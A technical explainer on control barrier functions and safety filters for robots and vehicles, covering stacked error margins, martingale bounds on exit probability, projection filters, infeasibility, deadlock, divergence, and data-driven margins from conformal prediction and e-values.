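Margins for different errors add up when the errors can occur together and push the same way. A sensor may read 1 newton low while a disturbance adds 2 newtons and the force rises further before the next reading. With γ = 0.2, a cautious designer lowers the limit by 2.5 newtons for sampling and 1 newton for the sensor, then adds a barrier margin of 2 newtons for the disturbance. If no errors occur, the force settles at 86.5 newtons. Putting all three amounts in the barrier margin instead would give c = 5.5, and the force would settle at 72.5 newtons. The extra 14 newtons would add no protection, because dividing by γ accounts for accumulation from step to step, and the sensor error and the rise between readings do not accumulate.

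Estimating w̄ from measurements can also cause double-counting. Engineers often compare each reading with the value predicted from the previous one. If both readings may be off by 1 newton, a real disturbance of 2 newtons can look like 4. A barrier margin based on 4 newtons, plus a sensor allowance, would hold the robot 21 newtons below its limit instead of 11. A constant error, such as a sensor always reading 1 newton low, cancels out of the comparison, so w̄ does not include it and the designer still has to add a margin for it.

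Adding worst cases is also too cautious for independent random errors. Standard deviations of 2 and 1 newtons combine to 2.2, not 3.

### Random errors over a limited run

A worst-case barrier margin can be far larger than needed for random errors. Cosner and colleagues simulated a system with a decay rate of 0.01 and errors of at most 1 unit. In the worst case, h can fall to −1/0.01 = −100. But if the errors are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation 1/3, the long-run standard deviation of h is only about 2.4.

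If the errors are unbounded, no margin guarantees safety for all time. Cosner and colleagues therefore bound the *exit probability*, the probability that the system leaves its safe set within K steps. Their proofs use *martingales*, random quantities whose expected next value equals their current value. In a *supermartingale*, the expected next value is at most the current value.

Suppose the pressing robot reaches 90 newtons and then commands no further change. The errors have a mean of zero, so the force is a martingale. If it is also never negative, *Ville's inequality* implies that the probability of it ever exceeding 100 newtons is at most 90%. If each run stops as soon as the force passes 100, the average force is still at most 90. The fraction p of runs that stop contributes at least 100p to this average, and the other runs contribute at least zero, so p is at most 90%.

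That bound holds for runs of any length, but it is weak because it ignores the size of the errors. *Freedman's inequality* also uses their variance and the largest amount δ by which h can fall below its expected value in one step. Let r = h₀/δ, where h₀ is the starting distance from the limit, and let v = Kσ²/δ², where σ is the standard deviation of each error. Then

P(exit within K steps) ≤ (v/(r + v))^(r + v) · e^r

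The proof uses an exponential function of the accumulated error, which gives large deviations much more weight. After a correction for the variance, this function is a nonnegative supermartingale, so the stopping argument applies again.

If each error is at most 2 newtons, with a standard deviation of 0.5, a robot that starts at 90 newtons has r = 5 and v = 6.25 over 100 steps. Freedman's inequality bounds its exit probability at 20%, and Ville's bounds it at 90%. If the errors are independent, the actual probability is about 4%. Starting at 80 newtons reduces Freedman's bound to 0.4% but Ville's only to 80%. A worst-case calculation can't rule out an exit in either case, because 100 errors of 2 newtons add up to 200.

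The bound weakens quickly if the policy keeps pushing toward the limit. Suppose the robot starts at zero force and the expected value of h falls by 20% per step, as the barrier condition with γ = 0.2 permits. The bound is 0.03% for ten steps but 89% for twenty. By then the average force is 98.8 newtons, so ordinary errors can take the actual force over the limit, and a barrier margin would keep the average lower.

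Cosner and colleagues tested their bound in 5,000 simulated trials of a two-legged robot walking around an obstacle. They defined h as the distance to the obstacle, which has no upper limit, so Ville's inequality did not apply. Freedman's inequality still applied, but in their separate tests on the simpler system, its bound was well above the observed failure rates.

Freedman's inequality requires a largest possible drop, which normally distributed errors do not have. *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami, 2026) instead applies the inequality with δ as a cutoff and adds K times the probability of a larger drop. For the robot at 90 newtons, with normal errors and a 2-newton cutoff, this general formula adds 3.4 percentage points and gives a bound of 23%. As with chance constraints, the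 result depends on knowing the tail of the error distribution.

### A guarantee that failed

*Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) stated a much stronger result for continuous time. According to its theorem, a system stays safe for all time with probability one if the expected rate of change of h is always at least −h. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) proved that the theorem is false and listed five later works that had used the guarantee.

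Their counterexample is *Brownian motion*, a continuous random path whose change over a time t has a normal distribution with mean zero and variance t. The safe set is all values of zero or more, and h is the value itself. The expected rate of change of h is zero, which is at least −h everywhere in the safe set, so the condition holds. But a path that starts at zero has a one-half probability of being negative at any given later time.

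The original proof divided time into intervals between crossings of a chosen level and argued from each interval to the next. But once Brownian motion reaches a level, it immediately crosses it infinitely often. The crossing times therefore all coincide, and the intervals never extend past the moment it first reaches the level.

So and colleagues also proved that barriers of the older 1/h type do guarantee safety with probability one. Near the edge, these barriers require the system to move away from the limit at an average rate of at least about σ²/h, where σ² is now the variance that the noise adds per unit of time. If the noise adds 1 square newton of variance per second, the robot must reduce its force at an average rate of 10 newtons per second when it is 0.1 newtons from the limit, and 1,000 newtons per second at 0.001 newtons.

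*Safety-Critical Control of Stochastic Systems using Stochastic Control Barrier Functions* (2021) had already noted that the required action has no upper bound at the edge of the safe set. So et al. add that even an unbounded action can be too weak if it grows too slowly. With constant noise, an action proportional to 1/√h still lets the system reach the edge with positive probability. Real motors can only supply a limited action, so a robot whose noise persists at the edge cannot be guaranteed to stay in the safe set. Nishimura and Hoshino (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability*, therefore also propose a barrier that gives the probability of staying in the safe set instead of a guarantee.

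## Safety filters that project actions onto a safe set

A safety filter sits between a policy and the machine. It passes a proposed action through unchanged if it satisfies the constraints, and otherwise replaces it with the nearest action that does, called the *projection* of the proposed action onto the safe set. Wabersich and colleagues describe an ideal filter that would minimise the total change over the machine's whole future. It would need every later proposal in advance, which is impossible when a person or a learning algorithm supplies them. Practical filters therefore minimise the change to the current action only.

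### The projection formula

The two robots from the earlier example share a plate with a 100-newton limit and now press on it with 80 newtons in total. With a decay rate of 0.2, the barrier condition lets the total rise by at most 4 newtons in the next step. If u₁ and u₂ are the changes in the two forces, the constraint is u₁ + u₂ ≤ 4. The policy proposes (6, 2), which would add 8 newtons.

In general, let p be the proposed action and let the constraint be a·u ≤ b. The filter then has to

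minimise |u − p|² subject to a·u ≤ b

This is a *quadratic program*, a problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. The barrier condition takes this linear form for many machines, even when their motion is nonlinear, because the rate of change of h depends linearly on the action. The values of a and b depend on the state, so the filter recalculates them at every step.

With a single constraint, the solution has a simple formula. Let s = a·p − b be the amount by which the proposal exceeds the limit. A permitted action must lower a·u by at least s. A change of length L lowers it by at most |a|L, and only if the change points directly against a. The shortest sufficient change therefore has length s/|a|, which gives

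u = p − (s/|a|²)a

For the two robots, a = (1, 1), |a|² = 2 and s = 4, so the filter subtracts 2 newtons from each command and returns (4, 0). Adding a barrier margin changes b. With c = 2, b falls from 4 to 2 and the filter returns (3, −1).

For a single pressing robot, the formula gives the smaller of the proposed action and γ(100 − F). Projection is then clipping with a bound that depends on the state.

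### Which part of the action the filter sacrifices

The result (4, 0) removes the second robot's entire increase, although the first robot's proposed increase was three times as large. Halving both commands to (3, 1) would also satisfy the constraint, but the straight-line distance from the proposal to (3, 1) is 3.16 newtons, compared with 2.83 for (4, 0).

A designer who prefers (3, 1) can change the measure of distance, for example by minimising g₁(u₁ − 6)² + g₂(u₂ − 2)². Each robot's share of the correction is then inversely proportional to its weight gᵢ.

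| Weights (g₁, g₂) | Filtered action |
|---|---|
| 1, 1 | (4, 0) |
| 1, 3 | (3, 1) |
| 3, 1 | (5, −1) |
| 1, 100 | (2.04, 1.96) |

*Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses the general version of the formula, in which a matrix G holds the weights and the correction is −s G⁻¹a/(a·G⁻¹a).

The last row of the table also shows the result when the software measures the second robot's force in tenths of a newton and weights both numbers equally. A 1-newton change in that force then counts as 10 units, or 100 after squaring, so the choice of unit determines which robot's force the filter changes more. The problem is harder to avoid when an action combines different quantities, such as a force and a steering angle, because no weighting is obviously neutral.

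A filter with several limits has to apply them together. Suppose the plate carries 108 newtons, the filter must remove 8 at once, and each robot can reduce its force by at most 5. If the policy proposes changes of (2, −4), projecting onto the constraint on the total alone gives (−1, −7). Clipping the second command to −5 then removes only 6 newtons. A quadratic program that includes the robots' limits returns (−3, −5), which removes all 8.

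Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, show when clipping gives the exact answer. Several constraints often restrict the same combination of commands, and then only the tightest bounds matter. If the different combinations are perpendicular under the weighted distance, the filter can clip each one separately. The designer can always choose weights that make independent combinations perpendicular, but those weights also determine which parts of the action the filter changes most.

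The method was tested on a simulated aircraft with upper and lower limits on its roll rate, sideslip angle and sideways load. The six constraints involved only two combinations of the aileron and rudder commands, so clipping each combination to its allowed range replaced solving the quadratic program. The sideways load peaked at 0.00771 g, within its limit of 0.008 g. With a filter that enforced only the roll and sideslip limits, it reached 0.00975 g.

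### Controlled invariance and other kinds of filter

A set is *controlled-invariant* if, from every state in it, some available action keeps the system inside. (Forward invariance describes a system whose controller is already fixed.) Hsu and colleagues stress that the set of all permitted states usually lacks this property. For example, once the pendulum is at 0.2 radians, no permitted torque could keep it within the permitted states. The *maximal safe set* contains every state from which some policy can stay safe forever, and a perfect filter would change only actions that could lead out of it. The common filters, except plain clipping, all rely on a controlled-invariant set but find it in different ways.

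*Clipping* limits each command to fixed bounds. For the two robots, bounds of 4 newtons would turn (6, 2) into (4, 2), which still adds 6 newtons in total. Bounds of 2 newtons would keep the total increase at 4 newtons or less, but would also rule out (4, 0) and (3, 1), which each add only 4.

*Switching to a backup controller* lets the policy act freely until the state reaches the edge of a set that the backup controller can keep it inside. Wabersich and colleagues tested this on a pendulum, with a backup controller that pulls it upright. The set they could prove safe is an ellipse covering about 17% of the permitted combinations of angle and speed, while the maximal safe set covers about 49% if the pendulum is treated as linear. The motor torque also chattered at the edge of the ellipse. Projection avoids this because its correction grows gradually from zero.

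As with the emergency manoeuvres described earlier, the filter can protect a larger set by simulating the backup controller at every step. This adds a constraint for each moment of the simulation, so there are infinitely many. In *Safety Filtering with an Infinite Number of Constraints*, Cohen, Ong and colleagues (2026) prove that the larger set is forward invariant when, at every state on its edge, none of the constraints that have reached zero are falling. The proof assumes that some direction of motion would raise all of those constraints at once. A computer can check only a finite number of moments, so the designer has to make sure that no violation occurs between them.

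*Reachability-based filters* compute the maximal safe set directly. They solve a Hamilton-Jacobi equation on a grid of states to find how well the best possible actions could keep the system within its limits from each state. The filter then only has to look up the current state and override the policy at the edge of the set. The method is hard to scale because the grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

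*Predictive safety filters* use robust MPC, but they choose the plan whose first action is closest to the proposed action. A longer horizon protects more states but takes more computation.

| Filter | Offline work | Online work | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Choose fixed bounds | Compare each command with its bounds | Commands stay within their bounds |
| Switching to a backup | Design the backup and find a set it never leaves | Check whether the state is at the edge | The state stays in that set |
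| Barrier projection | Find a valid barrier function | Apply the formula or solve a small quadratic program | The state stays in the safe set while a solution exists |
| Predictive filter | Calculate the terminal set and margins | Optimise a whole plan | Limits hold at every step if a first plan exists |
| Reachability-based filter | Compute the maximal safe set | Look up the state and override if necessary | Safety from every state where safety is possible |

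All the guarantees about states also require an accurate model, or margins that cover its errors.

### Braking distance and infeasible filters

A vehicle travelling at 2 metres per second that can brake at 4 metres per second squared needs 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 metres to stop. A delay of a tenth of a second adds 0.2 metres.

Suppose the barrier function is the distance to a wall, D, and the first decay rate is 5 per second. The vehicle's speed may be at most 5D, so the vehicle may travel at 2 m/s when it is 0.4 m from the wall. At that speed, the limit falls at 5 × 2 = 10 m/s². The filter therefore requires a deceleration of 10 m/s², but the brakes can supply only 4 m/s². No action satisfies the condition, and even full braking can't prevent a collision.

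A filter can be infeasible even when a collision is avoidable. With a decay rate of 3 per second, the vehicle is allowed to travel at 2 metres per second when it is 0.67 metres from the wall. The filter then requires a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, which is more than the brakes can provide, so it has no solution. Yet full braking would stop the vehicle 17 centimetres before the wall. A designer can program the filter to brake fully in such cases, but the proof for the barrier condition does not cover this response.

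One remedy is to lower the decay rate to 2 per second. At speeds up to 2 metres per second, the filter then never requires a deceleration above 4 metres per second squared, but a vehicle moving at 2 metres per second must be at least 1 metre from the wall, twice its braking distance. Subtracting the braking distance, as the cruise controller did, gives the barrier function D − v²/8 and allows the same speed at 0.5 metres. However, this requires a reliable value for the braking force, and a wet floor could make that value wrong.

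For linear systems with linear limits, Mousavi and colleagues give exact conditions for feasibility. With a single command, each barrier condition sets either a lower or an upper bound on it, and the actuator's limits add one of each. A permitted action exists exactly when the largest lower bound does not exceed the smallest upper bound. Machines with several commands need one such comparison for each independent combination of commands that the constraints restrict, provided the actuators can set these combinations independently. Since every bound is linear in the state, a linear program can check a whole region of states at once.

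Mousavi and colleagues give the example of an object with position x, velocity v and an acceleration u between −2 and 2. One of its five constraints is x + v + 1 ≥ 0. At x = 2 and v = −2.8, the left side is 0.2, and a decay rate of 1 lets it fall by at most 0.2 per second. Its rate of change is v + u, so u must be at least 2.6, which exceeds the limit of 2. Mousavi and colleagues halved the first decay rate of the two position constraints, which removed this state from the protected set. They then proved that a final decay rate of at least 7/19, or about 0.37, for all five constraints leaves a permitted action at every protected state.

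Raising the final decay rate loosens its condition but cannot remove every conflict. The rate multiplies the last function in the chain of barrier conditions, so it has no effect where that function is zero. This is true of the vehicle 0.4 metres from the wall, where no value of the second decay rate would reduce the deceleration needed. For bounded protected sets, Mousavi and colleagues' test distinguishes conflicts that tuning can remove from those that require a new design. Their proofs assume a linear, continuous-time model, so the nonlinear, sampled aircraft simulation provides only empirical support.

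The filter can be infeasible even with unlimited actuators. If a system must stay outside an elliptical region, the action may have no immediate effect on h in some states. Mousavi and colleagues prove that, for a linear system with one such region, the filter is feasible throughout the safe set either for every positive decay rate or for none.

### Deadlock

A filter can keep a machine safe and still prevent it from finishing its task. Suppose a robot moves across a floor toward a target and controls its velocity directly. Its policy commands a speed, in metres per second, equal to the remaining distance in metres. The robot starts 6 metres east of the target, and a round pillar with a radius of 1 metre is centred 3 metres east of the target.

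As the robot nears the pillar, it is 4 metres from the target and the policy proposes 4 metres per second due west. The filter permits no westward motion at the pillar's edge. The nearest permitted velocity is zero, because adding any sideways motion moves the velocity farther from the proposal. The robot stops and stays there, because the policy keeps proposing the same velocity. This is a *deadlock*, and its location is an *undesired equilibrium*. Even a perfect filter would stop the robot in the same place if it chose the nearest safe action.

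Mestres and colleagues prove that a projection filter can create such equilibria only on the edge of the safe set, where its correction exactly cancels the motion the policy would produce. Their location does not depend on the barrier function or decay rate, so a designer cannot remove the deadlock by changing either.

Whether a deadlock matters depends on how the robot moves near it. If the robot meets the pillar at an angle φ from the east-west line, the filter removes only the part of the velocity that points into the pillar, so the robot slides around the edge, away from the deadlock, at 3 sin φ metres per second. At 1 degree, it starts at only 5 centimetres per second but reaches the side of the pillar in about 1.6 seconds. This equilibrium is a *saddle*, which attracts the system along one direction and repels it along another. Only robots that start exactly on the line get stuck, and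 ordinary disturbances would soon free them.

A different policy can make the same point attract nearby robots, which then get stuck there. If the policy corrects north-south errors five times as strongly as east-west errors, it pulls the robot back toward the line faster than the robot slides away. Every robot that reaches the edge within about 41 degrees of the line then ends in the deadlock. Two new saddles appear, one on each side at about 41 degrees, for a total of three undesired equilibria. These counts agree with a theorem by Mestres and colleagues for two-dimensional systems with one bounded obstacle. In such systems, if every undesired equilibrium is either stable or a saddle, the saddles outnumber the stable ones by exactly one.

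*Characterization of the Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Planar Systems* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2024) analyses linear systems with two state variables and a round or elliptical obstacle. With one actuator, the filter always creates exactly one undesired equilibrium, a saddle, and the system reaches the target from almost every starting point if the decay rate is high enough. With two actuators, the filter can create up to three undesired equilibria, but the designer can always find a policy that leaves only one, a saddle. In the pillar example, correcting errors equally in both directions achieves this. The drawback is that the obstacle now restricts how the designer may tune the policy.

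When an obstacle leaves a hole in the safe set, the best a continuous controller can do is leave one unstable equilibrium, a saddle point, away from the target. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) attributes this to topology. If robots starting in a ring around a pillar all reached the target, with neighbouring robots always following neighbouring paths, the ring would have to shrink to a point without crossing the pillar, which is impossible.

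Some designers add a second constraint to the quadratic program. It requires a measure of the distance to the target to keep falling. At the deadlock the two constraints conflict, because getting closer to the target means moving into the pillar. The filter then has to relax the second constraint, so the robot stays where it is. Mestres and colleagues point out that such designs can also create equilibria in the interior of the safe set, where projection alone creates none.

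Obstacles with more complicated shapes can be worse. Mestres and colleagues construct one that creates a stable deadlock with every stabilising policy. A route planner could guide the robot around such an obstacle through intermediate targets, but this would require a map and more computation.

A filtered system can also keep moving without ever reaching its target. In another of their examples, a ball-shaped obstacle is in the way of a three-dimensional system that would otherwise spiral toward its target. The filtered system can circle on the ball's surface forever, whatever the decay rate. In two dimensions, a sufficiently high decay rate rules out such *limit cycles*, but it also weakens the protection against model errors.

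### When other states diverge

A barrier condition restricts one quantity, but enforcing it can make other quantities grow without bound. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with a three-variable system. The action u is the acceleration of an object with position x and velocity v, and the third variable, y, changes at the rate 3x + v + y. The filter must keep x at zero or above.

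Without the filter, a standard controller stabilises all three variables. Because y grows by itself, the controller can stop its growth from a positive value only by making 3x + v negative for a while. The filter prevents this. It keeps x nonnegative and, with the decay rates used in the example, also keeps 2x + v nonnegative, so their sum, 3x + v, is never negative. If y starts at 1, it is therefore at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000, after ten time units, even though the constraint on x holds throughout. If y's rate of change is 3x + v − y instead, y settles even with the filter.

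Control engineers call a system *minimum phase* if all its other states settle while the controller holds the chosen quantity constant. A safety filter can let h vary, because the system may move away from its limit as long as it never crosses it. Choi and colleagues therefore propose a weaker condition, that a controller can stabilise the other states while respecting the barrier condition. This extra freedom does not help for linear systems with one actuator, where the other states must still settle on their own.

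The condition can fail in ordinary machines. Kiss, Mestres and colleagues (2026) model a car with a safety filter in *Regions of Attraction of CBF-Based Safety Filters for Stable Planar Linear Systems*. The filter limits the car's sideslip, the angle between where it points and where it travels, to 2 degrees on one side. Without the filter, the car is stable at every speed. Below 12.9 metres per second it is also minimum phase, and the filtered car always returns to driving straight. Above that speed, a steering correction reduces the sideslip at first but increases it later, so the filter has to keep steering harder.

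At 30 metres per second, a filtered car with no sideslip recovers only if it is turning at between −5 and 29 degrees per second. Outside that range, the sideslip stays below 2 degrees while the car turns faster and faster. The linear model does not limit tyre grip, so a real car would skid before its turning rate became very large. The driver would then be better off without the filter, if exceeding 2 degrees of sideslip is less dangerous than a spin.

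Kiss and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for linear systems with two state variables, one actuator, a stable controller and one linear limit that the action affects directly. If the system is minimum phase, it returns to its target from every state at every decay rate. If the other state would grow at a constant rate or faster while the filter holds the system at the limit, the outcome varies by case. When that growth is exponential, the filter creates a saddle point on the limit, and the system never returns to its target from some safe states. If the unfiltered system also oscillates as it settles, the safe states from which the filtered system can return form a bounded region.

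*Dynamical Properties of Safety Filters for Linear Systems* (Mestres, Mousavi and Ames, 2026) gives two tests for larger linear systems. Both use the eigenvalues of a matrix, which are the system's characteristic growth rates while the filter is correcting the action. If any eigenvalue is a positive real number, some paths grow without bound. If no eigenvalue is zero, the filter creates an undesired equilibrium exactly when the number of positive real eigenvalues is odd. With a single actuator, both tests give the same results for every stabilising linear policy, decay rate and measure of distance, so tuning cannot prevent these failures and the designer has to change the limit or add an actuator.

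With a second actuator that affected y directly, Choi and colleagues could add a constraint that stabilised y while the filter kept x nonnegative. They also simulated a cart balancing a pole that must stay within 60 degrees of vertical. An ordinary filter kept the pole within this limit, but the cart drifted away. Adding a motor at the joint and a constraint on the cart's motion stopped the drift. The designer has to pay for the motor and make sure that the two constraints never conflict.

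With only one actuator and some drag on the cart, a specially designed controller could use the pole's angle to slow the cart. The cart still drifted at a decay rate of 2, but not at 10. The higher rate lets the pole approach its limit faster, and it can require stronger actions. The theory assumes no limit on actuator strength, so a real motor might not be able to produce them.

### Oscillation between two stable modes

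Switching between filtered and unfiltered operation can keep a system from settling, even if it is stable in both modes. In one three-variable example, Kiss and colleagues found that almost every path they computed ended in permanent oscillation, except those that started in a narrow region around the target. Another example, in which the unfiltered system was unstable, produced chaotic motion that touched the limit but never crossed it.

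Switching cannot build up motion if one energy-like quantity falls in both modes. Mestres, Mousavi and Ames express the search for such a quantity and a suitable policy as a pair of matrix inequalities that standard software can solve. In their simulation of an aircraft with a limit on its roll rate, a standard controller already met this condition. For other systems, the inequalities may have no solution even if the filtered system is stable.

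*Safe Stabilising Full-Order Affine Control Barrier Functions for Linear Systems (Extended)* (2026) derives a policy that satisfies the barrier condition by itself, so the filter never has to act. This removes the switching and guarantees both safety and stability, but it loses much of the convenience of a filter, which an engineer can add to an existing policy without redesigning it.

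## Estimating the margin from data

Engineers seldom know the largest possible error w̄ or the distribution of w in advance. They can estimate both by running the robot and recording its errors, but those errors depend partly on the margin in use, because the margin affects where the robot goes and what it does there.

Suppose the pressing robot's surface returns 1.4 newtons for every newton commanded. Engineers first run a cautious policy that commands at most 5 newtons per step and record errors of at most 2 newtons, so they choose a margin of 2 newtons and let the robot aim straight for 98. Starting at 60 newtons, the robot commands an increase of 38, gets an increase of 53.2 and reaches 113.2 newtons. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a circular dependence. The margin determines the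 controller, the controller determines the robot's path, and the path determines the errors used to estimate the margin.

### Split conformal prediction

*Split conformal prediction* is a rule for choosing a margin from recorded errors when the controller does not change. Engineers set aside some data as a *calibration set* and fit the model to the rest, because a model's errors on its own training data are usually too small. With n calibration errors and a permitted violation probability ε, the margin is the k-th smallest error, where

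k = (n + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up

With 99 errors and ε = 5%, k is 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error.

The proof requires the errors to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent errors from a single distribution have this property. If the next error is ranked with the 99 recorded ones and there are no ties, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, in which case it does not exceed the margin.

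In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) recommend the method for systems with learned components because it makes no assumption about the learned model or the shape of the error distribution. The earlier margins for chance constraints do depend on that shape.

A small ε requires a large amount of data. According to *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023), a pair of n and ε is feasible only if k is at most n. For ε = 0.1%, this requires at least 999 errors. With exactly 999, the margin is the largest error, and with fewer, the rule gives no finite margin.

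The rule can also cover whole runs. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use only the largest error in each run as a data point. Errors within a run may then depend on each other in any way, as long as the runs are exchangeable. But with only one data point from each run, a permitted probability of 0.1% per run requires 999 runs.

### What the guarantee averages over

*A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026), which applies the method to radiotherapy planning, states the guarantee as a probability over both the calibration set and the future case. Engineers usually calibrate once and keep the margin, so their violation rate depends on the particular calibration set they used. If the errors are independent and continuous, the true violation rate of a margin set from 99 errors averages 5% across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points.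 The rate is above 5% for about 44% of calibration sets and above 10% for about 2.5%.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues use a stricter rule to protect against an unlucky calibration set. With 200 runs and ε = 10%, the ordinary rule takes the 181st smallest value, while theirs takes the 196th. Their rule keeps the true violation rate at or below 10% for at least 90% of calibration sets.

The guarantee also holds only on average over situations. *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction* (2025) distinguishes this *marginal* coverage from *conditional* coverage, a stronger property that must hold for each kind of situation separately. If the pressing robot crosses an edge on 10% of its steps, and all its large errors happen there, an overall violation rate of 5% means a 50% rate at edges.

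### When the controller changes the data

Exchangeability can fail once the controller uses the calibrated margin, because the calibration errors came from a different policy. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues construct a system that is always safe under its original policy and always unsafe after calibration. In their example, a quantity x starts between 0 and 1 and must not become negative. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, but the true rate is −(1 + x)u, so every action moves x in the opposite direction to the one predicted.

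The original policy always uses u = −0.3, which makes x rise. For ε = 10% and runs of two time units, calibration gives a margin of about 1.34. With that margin and a decay rate of 0.5, the barrier condition requires u to be at least 0.84 whenever x is between 0 and 1. According to the model, this keeps x away from zero. In reality, it drives x below zero in every run, and the model error always exceeds the margin.

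A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, and engineers would probably notice it. The same researchers also simulated a robot in a maze with 17 round obstacles, where the model error was strongest near the obstacles. They wanted the margin to cover each run's largest model error in 90% of runs. A margin calibrated once did so in 66.8% of runs, and recalibrating after every policy change raised this to 87.2%. The robot stayed in the safe set in every run, probably because the barrier condition allows for an error pointing straight at an obstacle and most errors point elsewhere. In a separate pendulum test, calibrating once worked well.

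Their solution is to recalibrate repeatedly and add an allowance for the effect of the new margin itself. Suppose that changing the margin by 1 newton can change a run's largest error by at most κ newtons. If the current margin is r and the latest calibration gives q, the next margin r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|

With κ = 0.3 and a current margin of 2 newtons, a calibrated value of 3 newtons raises the margin to 3.43 newtons. A calibrated value of 1 newton lowers it to 1.23 newtons, a smaller reduction than using the calibrated value directly would give.

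In the maze, this method's margin covered the largest error in 99.8% of runs. This is well above the 90% target, so the margin was larger than it had to be. The method needed 200 new calibration runs for each update. It also needs a value for κ, and the value given by the general formula grows exponentially with the length of a run.

### Gaussian processes and sampled scenarios

Gaussian-process regression, a popular data-driven model according to Wabersich and colleagues, estimates the error as a function of the state, so engineers can collect data under one policy and use the estimate with another. The method treats the unknown error as a random function that takes similar values at nearby states. It gives an estimate and a standard deviation for each state, and the margin is a multiple of that standard deviation. The margin is small where the robot has collected data and large elsewhere.

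The key assumption is the *kernel*, a formula for how quickly the similarity fades with distance. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 newtons before any measurement, and engineers then take a noise-free measurement of the error at a force of 50 newtons. With the common squared-exponential kernel and a length scale of 10 newtons, the standard deviation falls to 0.4 newtons at a force of 52 newtons and to 1.6 at 60. With a length scale of 30 newtons, it falls to 0.65 at 60. The longer length scale therefore makes the margin at 60 newtons less than half as large, which is too small if the error changes quickly with force.

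Lindemann and colleagues compare conformal prediction with *scenario optimisation*, which requires the controller to respect its limits for every error in a randomly sampled set. For a single margin, this means using the largest sampled error. With N independent samples from a continuous distribution, the probability that this margin's true violation rate is above ε is (1 − ε)^N, so 299 samples give 95% confidence in a rate of at most 1%. A controller that adjusts several quantities to the same samples generally needs more of them. The samples must also come from the conditions the robot will meet in operation, so a change of policy can invalidate this guarantee too.

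### Adaptive conformal inference

Engineers can instead let the margin change during operation. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, reject the assumption that flight data are exchangeable, because successive errors are correlated and the wind changes. Their 38-gram quadrotor flew around two obstacles in a wind of 7.6 metres per second and updated its error bound ten times a second, giving recent errors more weight. The safety guarantee also assumes that the dynamics and the flight path are smooth.

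Giving old errors less weight limits how small ε can be. If each error counts 1% less than the one after it, all past errors together never count for more than 99 new ones. The rule then gives no finite margin for ε below 1%, however long the quadrotor flies.

*Adaptive conformal inference* keeps the past errors but adjusts how cautiously the controller uses them. The controller sets its margin to the (1 − a) quantile of past errors, where a is a working level that changes after every step:

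a(next) = a + λ(ε − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the error exceeded the margin and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the speed of adjustment. With ε = 20% and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers a by 0.04, which tends to raise the margin, and a step without a miss raises a by 0.01.

These adjustments limit the total number of misses for any sequence of errors. When a is negative, the margin is infinite and no miss can happen, so a never falls below −λ. Over T steps with M misses, a changes by λ(εT − M). M is therefore at most εT + (a₁ + λ)/λ, where a₁ is the starting level. If a starts at 0.2, the controller misses at most 205 times in 1,000 steps.

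In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) apply this to a safety filter trained on images. The filter estimates how safe each proposed action is and switches to a learned safe policy if the estimate falls below a threshold. They raise this threshold by a margin that depends on how much the filter overestimated safety in the past.

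The filter was tested on a simulated car that had to reach a series of goals among obstacles, in 25 runs of 1,000 steps. Without a filter, the car averaged 287 unsafe steps and 5.92 goals per run. A fixed threshold reduced the unsafe steps to 140, and the adaptive threshold reduced them to 54 with ε = 50% and 20 with ε = 10%. The car also reached fewer goals, averaging 1.16 per run with the fixed threshold and 0.80 with the strictest adaptive one. The unsafe steps are not collisions but steps where the learned safety estimate was negative, so the same imperfect estimate was used both to run the filter and to evaluate it.

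Huriot and colleagues describe their guarantee as soft because it limits the average number of misses over a long period. The risk at a given moment can be much higher than that average. A robot that repeatedly spends four steps in the open and one beside a wall can miss on every step beside the wall and still meet a 20% target. The easy steps in the open make this more likely because they raise a, which reduces the margin just before the robot returns to the wall.

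### Betting against a margin

In *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026) aim to limit the risk at every step. Their controller starts with a full margin that engineers already know to be safe, then looks for a smaller barrier margin while the robot works. Engineers list several *candidate margins* in advance. After each step, the controller calculates a loss, which is how far h fell short of its predicted value. For the pressing robot, the loss equals w if the force was higher than predicted, and zero otherwise.

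For each candidate, the controller tests the hypothesis that the candidate is too small. For example, "too small" could mean that the loss exceeds the candidate with a probability of at least 10% at every step. The test uses an *e-value*, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

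In an example by Trakas and colleagues, the bettor starts with a capital of 1. The capital grows by 5% after every step on which the loss stays within the candidate margin, and shrinks by 45% after every step on which it does not. If the risk is exactly 10%, the capital is multiplied on average by

0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1

so the bettor expects no gain. At a higher risk, the bettor expects to lose. Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the capital ever reaches 20 to 1/20, or 5%. After 62 clean steps the capital is 1.05^62, or about 20.6, and the controller certifies the candidate.

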